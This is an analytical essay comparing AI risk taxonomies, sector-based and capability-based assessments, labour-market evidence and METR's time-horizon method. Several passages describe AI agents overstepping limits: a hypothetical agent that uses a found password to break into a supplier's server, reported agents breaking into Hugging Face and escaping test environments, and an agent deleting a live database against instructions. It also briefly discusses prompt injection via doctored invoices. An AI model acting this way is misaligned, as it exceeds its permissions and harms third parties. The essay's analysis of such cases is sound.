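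A commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX failures accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. If other people understand the word the same way, a careless developer has good reason to call its failures structural to avoid blame.

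### Asking who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, put accountability first. They limit themselves to harm on the scale of a whole society and sort it with a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
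2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected", as when someone finds an unforeseen use for a research prototype.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed wilful indifference, for instance by tolerating misinformation as a side effect of making money.
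5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If so, it is state weaponisation, and if not, criminal weaponisation.

Each question has a yes or no answer, so every case falls into one of the six types. Critch and Russell take this approach from the fault trees used in safety engineering, but they point out that covering every case doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

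By that standard the first question is the most valuable of the five. It covers harms like the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse that damage, but Critch and Russell then tell a story in which they could not. Firms automate their management because their competitors have done so, and automated firms prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. Eventually the automated firms in construction, freight, materials and manufacturing supply each other in a closed loop that needs no people, and it uses up farmland and drinking water while governments argue about when to shut it down. No single firm sets out to do this. Because the story is fiction, it can show that such a path is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

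The tree gives strange results when outsiders misuse a legitimate product. If thousands of criminals used a commercial chatbot for fraud, on a scale that damaged trust in banking, Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report would classify the harm as malicious use. But the tree's questions are about the chatbot's creators, who did not intend harm. Applied literally, the tree would classify the harm as "worse than expected" if the company failed to foresee the fraud, and as wilful indifference if it foresaw the fraud and carried on. An analyst could avoid this by treating a criminal who adapts the chatbot as a creator, but that does not cover criminals who simply type in requests. A lawyer deciding whether to sue the company might still find the tree's classification more useful than the Safety Report's.

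### Races, organisations and rogue systems

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the structural and accidental causes differently. It sorts risks into four categories, each with its own type of cause. Malicious use is intentional. The AI race is structural, as competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents in the complex institutions that build and run AI. The last category is rogue AIs, which people cannot control, and here the cause is internal to the AI system.

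Hendrycks and colleagues propose different remedies for each category. Against malicious use, they suggest better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. To show why access matters, they cite a 2022 case in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. Against a race, they want safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. They recommend that organisations use audits, several layers of defence and strong information security. Rogue AI is the more technical problem, and they mainly suggest research.

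Separating organisational failure from rogue AI improves on a single class of malfunctions, because a company can fix a poor safety culture without learning anything new about how models work. But the categories still overlap. The deliberate release of an uncontrolled AI agent is classed as malicious use, although it results in a rogue AI, and the theft of a model by criminals is an organisational risk despite the thieves' malicious intent.

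Two recent schemes with Chinese authors differ in how closely they sort risks by cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes a 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. This is almost the same as the Safety Report's scheme, except that loss of control has its own class. A member of Concordia AI belongs to the Safety Report's writing group, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers in different countries arrive at the same classes independently.

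In the World Internet Conference's report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sort risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. These areas can overlap because misuse is a cause, information and critical systems are things that can be damaged, and "catastrophic" describes the size of the harm. A criminal's use of AI to shut down a national power grid could fall under misuse, critical systems and catastrophic risks. Both schemes are separate from the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, so neither is a guide to official policy.

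### What the MIT repository found

Slattery and colleagues set out to collect the many schemes in circulation and see what each one covered. On 4 April 2024 they searched a database of academic papers and seven servers for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising papers to the front of the queue. To check the search, they had chosen four key papers that it should find. A bug left one of these several thousand places down the queue, but after switching to a different model, both researchers found it within the first two records. This stage and the first round of expert advice produced 43 documents, and later recommendations added 31.

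The team then coded a sample of risks with an existing taxonomy, changed whatever did not fit, and repeated the process until the categories were stable. For causes, they started from a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Critch and Russell had criticised Yampolskiy's scheme for assuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention, when several systems with different makers may be involved. In the revised version, such cases can go under "other".

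For the second scheme, which sorts risks by the kind of harm, the team began with a taxonomy of language-model risks and ended with seven domains:

- unfair treatment and offensive content
- loss of privacy and weak security
- false information
- deliberate misuse
- people's relationships with AI, including overreliance
- damage to the economy, society and the environment
- failures and limits of the AI systems themselves

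The separation between causes and effects is incomplete. Deliberate misuse and system failure are causes, and fraud is classified by who commits it rather than by its effects.

The first version of the database, in August 2024, had about 770 risks. It now has more than 1,700, and the repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, divides them into 24 subdomains. The team records each framework's categories in their original wording, so a danger that appears in 30 frameworks can produce 30 entries. The growth in entries therefore doesn't show that the number of dangers has more than doubled.

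The most useful result is that the average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains (the range was 1 to 20). Slattery and colleagues had excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk, so specialised work does not explain the low average. Some of the shortfall is inevitable, because the team built the subdomains by combining everyone's lists, and no one list is likely to match the combination. Still, an official who relies on one framework will probably miss most of what other experts have thought worth listing. The Safety Report's eight risks roughly match seven of the subdomains, or nine with false information and overreliance included, so the best-known international assessment is about as broad as the average framework.

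Frameworks attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and described 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. One researcher coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether others would code them the same way, so the gap between 42% and 38% is too small to mean much. The difference in timing was larger. Frameworks placed 62% of risks after deployment and only 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues worry that this could divert attention from dangers during development, such as the false dosing records in the hospital example. They cannot say what the right share would be, since they did not measure how likely or severe any risk is.

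### Where ethics and safety researchers look for causes

The choice of causes also depends on which research community an author belongs to. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared AI ethics with AI safety by analysing 3,555 research papers rather than published taxonomies. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so its 1,780 papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up categories of risks and remedies, and one of the two assigned each paper to up to three categories based on its title and abstract.

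A comparison of AI ethics and AI safety research found that ethics researchers have long studied injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. For example, an ethics researcher might trace a family's wrongly refused benefit back to the agency that bought the software, while a safety researcher might work out what could follow from a model that can deceive its testers. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, research that others cannot reproduce and inadequate governance. These are mostly conditions that let harm happen, whatever form it takes, which is some reason to think the two groups would agree more easily on a list of causes than on a list of the worst outcomes.

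The two fields have so far made little attempt to engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, they classed 59 as connecting the fields, 72 as acknowledging the other field but keeping to a separate agenda, and 32 as attacking it.

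The 95.4% figure is good evidence that the two literatures are separate, but not that they are hostile to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but any paper that never mentioned the other field got the lowest score for engagement. Someone writing about a faster way to test image classifiers could get that score without refusing to engage with the other field.

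### An intrusion nobody asked for

AI agents are a hard test for all these schemes. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to finish a sales report by Friday. Some of the figures are on a supplier's server, to which the agent has no access. It finds an old password in an email, logs in and copies them. Nobody told it to break in. (METR reported a far more serious intrusion from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face.)

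This is a malfunction under the definitions of Bengio and colleagues, because the agent acted against its user's intentions. But the supplier's security staff will see a cyberattack, which the Safety Report lists under malicious use. The type of malfunction is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and the retailer can switch the agent off. The remaining category is reliability, which fits poorly because the agent finished the job on time.

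The other schemes don't settle how to classify the break-in. Under Slattery and colleagues' definitions, the AI system caused it intentionally, because it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues could class it as a case of rogue AI, because the agent pursued a flawed objective to an extreme, or as an organisational failure, because the retailer let the agent read emails containing passwords. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call it an accident, unless the developer had removed the agent's requests for permission because rival agents worked faster without them.

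The best reason to keep these overlapping categories is that each leads to a different remedy. The supplier can require a second proof of identity at login, which would also stop a human thief. The retailer can keep the agent out of its email. The developer can train the agent to stop when it lacks permission, and a regulator can require every developer to keep the permission requests, so that none loses customers over them. The intrusion need not be assigned to a single class, so these measures can be used together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue similarly when they offer the structural perspective as a complement to the other two, as do Critch and Russell when they judge a taxonomy by the interventions it suggests.

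This defence has limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views on 24 risks, found that for most risks the experts gave primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. If the same few groups have to deal with nearly every risk, knowing the cause of a harm does little to help a government decide whom to contact. It still helps the government decide what to ask for, because a developer would respond to misuse by restricting access and to a malfunction by retraining the model.

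The remedy can depend on a harm's urgency and consequences as well as its cause. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend rapid containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, long-term monitoring for those that build up slowly, and testing before deployment for those that may be widespread and hard to reverse. An intrusion spreading from server to server, for example, needs containment within the hour, and responders can find out later whether a criminal or an AI agent started it.

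Overlapping categories can distort incident counts. If one agency records the retailer's case as a cyberattack and another as a malfunction, adding their totals will count the case twice. Slattery and colleagues avoid double counting in their domain scheme by putting each risk only in its most relevant category, but that hides the other categories it belongs to. An incident register could instead record the facts of each case separately. For the retailer's case, it would record that an agent acted, that no person intended the intrusion, that the password was in an email, and that the developer had removed the permission requests. Officials could then count the cases that share any one of these facts without first agreeing on how to categorise them.

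## Sorting findings by sector and by who is affected

Assessors can sort findings by sector, meaning the part of the economy or public life where an effect appears. They can also sort by the people affected, such as children, women or young workers. A school inspector who wants to know how AI affects pupils, for example, would get little help from a list of causes. She needs the evidence on classrooms in one place, whether a harm began with a malicious classmate or with pupils relying too much on a tutoring program that works well.

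The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does some of both, in two layers. It begins with eight findings that cut across subjects:

1. Capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them.
2. Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models.
3. The inputs and outcomes of AI are uneven across countries and languages.
4. The "AI divide" concerns the capacity to influence AI development as well as access to it.
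5. AI needs a supportive environment to be useful.
6. AI agents are a step change for governance.
7. AI can erode a society's shared sense of reality.
8. AI is transforming human rights, including children's rights.

The panel then goes through the evidence again in seven domains:

- AI science
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
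- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Only some of these categories, such as health and farming, are sectors in the ordinary sense. Child safety is defined by the people at risk.

### One topic in six places

Deepfakes are AI-generated or altered images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. They show how the layers work together, because the UN panel discusses them, or synthetic media in general, under three findings and three domains.

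| Where | What the panel adds |
|---|---|
| Finding on uneven outcomes | Most targets of deepfake pornography are women, and attacks on female journalists can discourage civic participation |
| Finding on shared reality | Once deepfakes exist, a liar can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake |
| Finding on human rights | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
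| Security domain | The public and institutions are losing the ability to recognise authentic material |
| Democracy domain | Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024 |
| Child safety domain | Sexualised images of children appear again, beside the risks of AI toys and companions |

The findings connect harms that different officials handle. An electoral commission and a child protection agency rarely work together, but both have to deal with software that can put anyone's face in a fake image or video. The domains give each official more of the detail they need. Under democracy, for example, the panel describes automated phone calls that used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to urge people not to vote in a primary election.

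Sorting findings in two layers leads to repetition. The panel defines the "liar's dividend", the benefit dishonest people get from being able to call real evidence fake, in almost the same words in both layers. Some claims also change when they are repeated. Under uneven outcomes, the panel's claim about female targets concerns deepfake pornography, but under democracy the claim is that 99% of all deepfake videos have female targets, which is hard to reconcile with the many fakes of politicians. Similarly, the executive summary gives over 60% as the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945, while the economic domain gives roughly 60% as the share of American employment in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Anyone who quotes the panel on a topic should first compare all its passages on that topic.

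### Chapters and impact areas

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, has nine chapters that are not grouped into larger parts. Four cover fields where people use AI or feel its effects: the economy, science, medicine and education. The other five cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, policy and public opinion. Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time.

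This layout can give a hospital manager a balanced picture. Doctors in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time on notes when software wrote them, but only 5% of the more than 500 clinical AI studies in one review used real clinical data. She may well buy the note-taking software and wait for better trials of anything that makes diagnoses. Subjects that cross fields are harder to find. For example, the environmental figures are in the research and development chapter, and deepfakes have no chapter of their own.

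Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh place each risk in one of their five overlapping areas according to its main effect, so deepfakes can fall under different areas depending on the victim. Since April 2025, criminals have used AI-generated voices of senior American officials to gain access to people's accounts and money, which comes under misuse and crime. A fake video claiming that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's 2025 presidential election comes under information integrity. The UN panel gives deepfake fraud much less attention, so a bank would learn more from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

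The assessments also evaluate the evidence in each area. Misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm. Effects on employment, education and people's thinking build up slowly. The evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion.

They take their incident numbers from an OECD monitor of media reports, which recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The 2025 totals differ almost thirteenfold, so neither measures how often AI does harm. The OECD monitor includes hazards and sorts news stories automatically, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that its totals also depend on what journalists choose to cover.

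### From technology to outcome

A sector heading shows where an effect appeared but not why it was absent at a similar clinic or firm. To explain such differences, the UN panel uses its chain from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes.

Its example of eye screening in India shows what each stage requires, although the outcome there is better health. The technology is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in a photograph. A clinic has access once it has a camera and a way to run the model, and it has adopted the tool once nurses use it routinely. Diffusion is the spread to other clinics. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India, and thousands have kept their sight because an existing care network gave patients the treatment they needed, without which accurate diagnoses would not have prevented blindness.

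Progress can stop at any step, including the one from technology to access. A quarter of the world's population is offline, and people who are online may speak a language that the model handles badly. A clinic may therefore have a translation tool that it can't safely use. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

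The panel lists high upfront costs, uncertain returns, resistance to change and difficulty in finding a worthwhile use as barriers between access to AI and adoption. Staff also need to know how to use it. About a third of teachers reported using AI in 2024, and the most common reason the others gave for not using it was a lack of knowledge and skills.

Diffusion then depends on how many other organisations have the money, data and skills to follow. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, more than 40% of EU enterprises in information and communication, and in professional and technical services, used AI in 2025. Adoption in manufacturing, retail and construction multiplied between 2023 and 2025, but from a lower level.

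Even wide use may not improve the outcome. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, an ordinary chatbot raised mathematics practice scores by 48%, the UN panel reports. But once they lost access to the chatbot, those pupils scored about 17% lower in examinations than pupils who had never had it, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. A chatbot designed to give hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later shortfall. For firms, the UN panel points to a "productivity J-curve", in which companies must first spend on training, data and reorganisation, so output may rise only years after the technology improves.

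The chain fits benefits better than harms. A hospital needs money, training and follow-up care before AI helps its patients, but a pupil can make a sexualised image of a classmate as soon as he has access to an app, even if no firm or school in the country has adopted AI.

### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The UN panel's main evidence that institutions shape the outcome is a contrast between two studies. One found a relative decline of roughly 15% among young Americans in exposed jobs, and the other found near-zero effects in Denmark. Institutions may well matter, but the studies also differ in ways other than country.

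The American figure comes from an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), and the Danish one from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025).

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with the decline among those aged 22 to 25 | 25,000 workers of all ages in 11 exposed occupations |
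| Measure of AI | How exposed an occupation is, whether or not a given worker uses AI | Workers' own reports of chatbot use, and whether their employers encourage it |
| Comparison | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | Workers and workplaces with more and less use of chatbots |
| Period | To July 2025 for the 15% figure | Surveys in late 2023 and in 2024, linked to official records |

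Suppose an accountancy firm gives its staff a chatbot and stops recruiting graduates, but keeps existing employees on the same hours and pay. A study that follows those employees would find almost no effect, while a study that counts young accountants would find a decline. Both results could be correct, and both could occur in either Denmark or the United States. Danish employers can also dismiss staff fairly easily by European standards, so strict job protection is not an obvious explanation for the Danish result.

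The American gap has since widened from 15% to 19%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated with payroll data to June 2026, is the source of the 19% that the AI100 panel cites. Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* gives 15% for the version with data to July 2025. The gap compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If both groups started with 1,000 workers and the less exposed group grew to 1,100, a 19% gap would leave 891 in the more exposed group, a fall of 11%.

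*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) gives a similar number, but for an actual decline in a single occupation. It reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

In the 2025 version of the American study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result held when they left out technology companies. This weakens the obvious objection that those companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The result is harder to reconcile with Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), which found no sign that exposure to AI was related to changes in American employment or unemployment. Both teams studied the United States, so national institutions can't explain their disagreement. It may come from a difference in method, which could also explain part of the contrast with the Danish results.

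There are also signs of the American pattern in countries with different institutions. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain. In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI, according to Bank of Korea research cited by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The Korean researchers could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

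The contrast between Denmark and the United States is therefore weak evidence about institutions. A better test would repeat the American comparison for each age group, using Danish employment records up to 2026.

The American study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is much stronger evidence for sorting results by who is affected. It found no widespread job displacement and no comparable gap among experienced workers. A finance minister who looked only at total employment would therefore miss a problem that a university careers adviser would readily see.

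### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the strongest case for judging AI by its slow progress through particular sectors. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and they expect the economic transformation to take decades. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

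Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion. Each has its own speed limit. A developer can improve a model within months, but a hospital needs longer to find out whether a product works on its own patients. They cite a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The history of electricity also supports their view. The UN panel notes that factories had electric power decades before clear gains in productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors.

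If they are right, an assessor should spend less time on the latest model and more on hospitals, courts and banks, where regulators already influence how quickly anyone may use it.

Critics can reply that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 88% of organisations use AI in some form. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the number of users is a poor guide to the depth of use. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Later figures fit this answer fairly well. In the same AI Index, the share of organisations deploying AI agents is still in single digits in nearly every business function. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*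 shows no decisive evidence of an economic transformation, although use of generative AI at work is still rising towards 50% in two of the three surveys it compares.

General-purpose agents are a more serious challenge. Owners of steam-powered factories had to rebuild them to benefit from electricity, but an agent that can operate a computer can use the software a company already has. The same agent might work in both accounts and logistics. If so, the slowest part of the process, inventing a separate product for each sector, is no longer necessary. Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that agents' success rate on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from 12% to about 66%.

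Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a more general tool takes less effort to apply to a new task, but its users still have to learn what goes wrong in each setting. They learn this by using it on a small scale first, as the makers of self-driving cars did for years. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform then separated test databases from live ones. Firms in other sectors will take time to have their own accidents and add their own safeguards.

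This answer is convincing for medicine, where a mistake can kill and a named doctor is responsible. It is much less convincing for software, where programmers can test an agent's work in minutes and run it on machines they already own. AI developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, according to the UN panel. So "decades" may be a good estimate for hospitals but not for software companies, which build the next generation of AI.

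Slow diffusion also offers little protection against criminals, who can adopt new tools without institutional approval. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email filters that block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. This approach makes sense for fraud, which happens often enough for providers to improve their filters, but it is less reassuring for an attack that has never happened before.

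### Thirty-seven risks from India's public services

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in tying risks to particular sectors. The team began by considering what happens when AI is introduced into digital public goods, the shared systems on which Indian public services run. They collected cases and grouped similar ones into 37 classes of risk. The current version focuses on education and lending, with agriculture and health care to follow.

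They built the taxonomy from the bottom up because they think lists written elsewhere overlook Indian conditions, and their examples support this. A credit model trained on the histories of upper-caste city dwellers can reproduce caste exclusion in its loan decisions. One trained on people with monthly salaries may classify a farmer's seasonal income as erratic and reject his application. In schools, state-issued tablets run a version of Android too old for the new learning app, so classes go back to paper. An assessor in London or San Francisco probably wouldn't think of the tablet problem, but an official in charge of rural schools needs to know about it before spending the budget.

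Aggarwal and colleagues count something as a safety risk if a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce it. They include a credit model's unfair treatment of farmers, for example, because retraining could make the model fairer. They put job losses and the decline of people's mental abilities in a separate category of systemic risks, which technical changes alone cannot solve.

They also exclude six dangers as "existential or catastrophic":

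- superintelligent systems that escape human oversight
- systems that seize vital resources in pursuit of a badly specified goal
- so much synthetic media that people no longer share any basic facts
- a decline in human memory and reasoning over decades
- job losses across the whole economy
- foreign control of data and computing power, except where it causes an observable incident in an Indian system

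They exclude these possibilities because they remain speculative in India's current use of AI and lie outside the evidence from its digital public goods, but they add that the possibilities deserve serious study elsewhere. This limit is reasonable for an auditor of lending software, who cannot test a loan model for a risk such as the loss of shared reality.

Aggarwal and colleagues do not apply this boundary consistently. They exclude an escaping superintelligence only because there are no recorded cases. The question about a new version would not exclude it, since a better-designed one might not escape. But their taxonomy has a class for dangerous capabilities, which they illustrate with a model that gives non-experts instructions for making harmful biological compounds. They describe no Indian incident of that kind, so their own standard of evidence, applied strictly, would have removed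 the example. The taxonomy also has a class for inequality and unemployment, even though they exclude economy-wide job losses.

### Harms between sectors and harms without a record

Sector-based assessments have trouble with failures that share a source. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, found in 2025 that financial firms depend on a few suppliers of specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models. Hospitals and schools may well use the same suppliers. If one cloud service failed for a day, a bank might stop approving loans, a hospital might lose its note-taking software and a ministry might be unable to answer benefit claims. Each supervisor would record a manageable disruption in its own sector, but none would record the much bigger problem of a person who lost access to her salary, her doctor and her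 benefits on the same day. The UN panel's cross-cutting findings partly remedy this by covering concentrated supply and its effects on different people in one document.

Dangers that haven't yet occurred are even harder to sort by sector, because assessors usually list what has already happened in each one. Aggarwal and colleagues published their list in February 2026. By November, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh could point to documented cases in which frontier models had left their test environments and affected real systems. These cases show how quickly a speculative danger can become a documented one, though they don't prove that a superintelligence will escape.

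In 2026, AI models found some software flaws that were not specific to any one sector and had no record of harm. The UN panel reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, in tests, discovered a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A frontier model also used flaws that were already public to produce reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer running Linux, which most of the world's servers use. Banks, hospitals and power companies run such servers. The developers found the danger by testing what the model could do, and a search of any one sector's past incidents would not have revealed it.

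## Judging AI by what it can do

Assessors can also start with what a model can do, before asking who will use it or in which sector. This approach assumes three linked steps. A developer or an outside tester first measures an ability, such as finding flaws in software. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level the developer or a regulator set in advance. If the result reaches that threshold, the developer must add a safeguard, such as letting only vetted customers use the model. The bank with the invoice-paying agent, for instance, might let the agent pay only once it had ignored the hidden instructions in 990 of 1,000 doctored invoices.

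Any of the links can fail. The doctored invoices may not resemble the ones that fraudsters send. The threshold may be too low, because if 10,000 doctored invoices arrive in a year, an agent that barely passes will pay 100 of them. Withholding the power to pay offers no protection if the agent can find a colleague's password.

### Thresholds in use

The best-known thresholds are set by AI developers. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at the next level down, High, need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its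 full cyber capabilities. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds and CB-2 for novel ones. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four risks that its signatories must assess for their most advanced models:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
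- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

These are systemic risks as the AI Act defines them. The list does not include job losses, and it would be hard to design a test to predict, before a model's release, how many junior copywriters it will put out of work.

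Many thresholds are vague. Jackson and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", applied to help with biological weapons, identifies the right concern but sets no enforceable number. California's law on frontier AI is more exact. It defines catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To find out whether its model poses such a risk, a developer has to estimate what people would do with the model as well as test its capabilities.

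Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the autumn of 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had probably already passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", though that depends on whether a near-doubling counts as dramatic.

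According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement instead of checking it. Outside tests also don't necessarily check whether a developer has complied with a threshold. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) gathered evidence about the model's effect on AI research but did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

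### What the developers have promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how a company should tie its safeguards to the risk it will accept. The company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses one measurable indicator of danger and another of how well its safeguards work, and commits to a rule that if the danger indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching one. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company pauses development or deployment until they can.

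They compared the published frameworks of twelve developers with this ideal, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%. That figure is the hardest for the companies to explain away, because competitors have already made every commitment it includes.

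The low scores call for cautious interpretation. The criteria build on a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, had proposed with others, and a different team might have chosen different criteria. The scores also describe written commitments, so a careful company would score badly if its document were short, and a careless one could score well by promising a lot.

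Some of the gaps are in central parts of the capability approach. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its threshold relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and a company can only set a threshold for a danger that someone has thought of. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so if one relaxes its standards, the others have an excuse to follow. Independent internal checks are also scarce, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

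Laws are starting to rely on developers' own frameworks. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines give companies a reason to commit to less, unless the law also specifies what they must commit to.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

All these thresholds require a way to measure ability. METR's time horizon is probably the most cited measurement of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for five hours.

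METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task, normally six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length, a method known as logistic regression, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The curve has this form:

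p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs to complete the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

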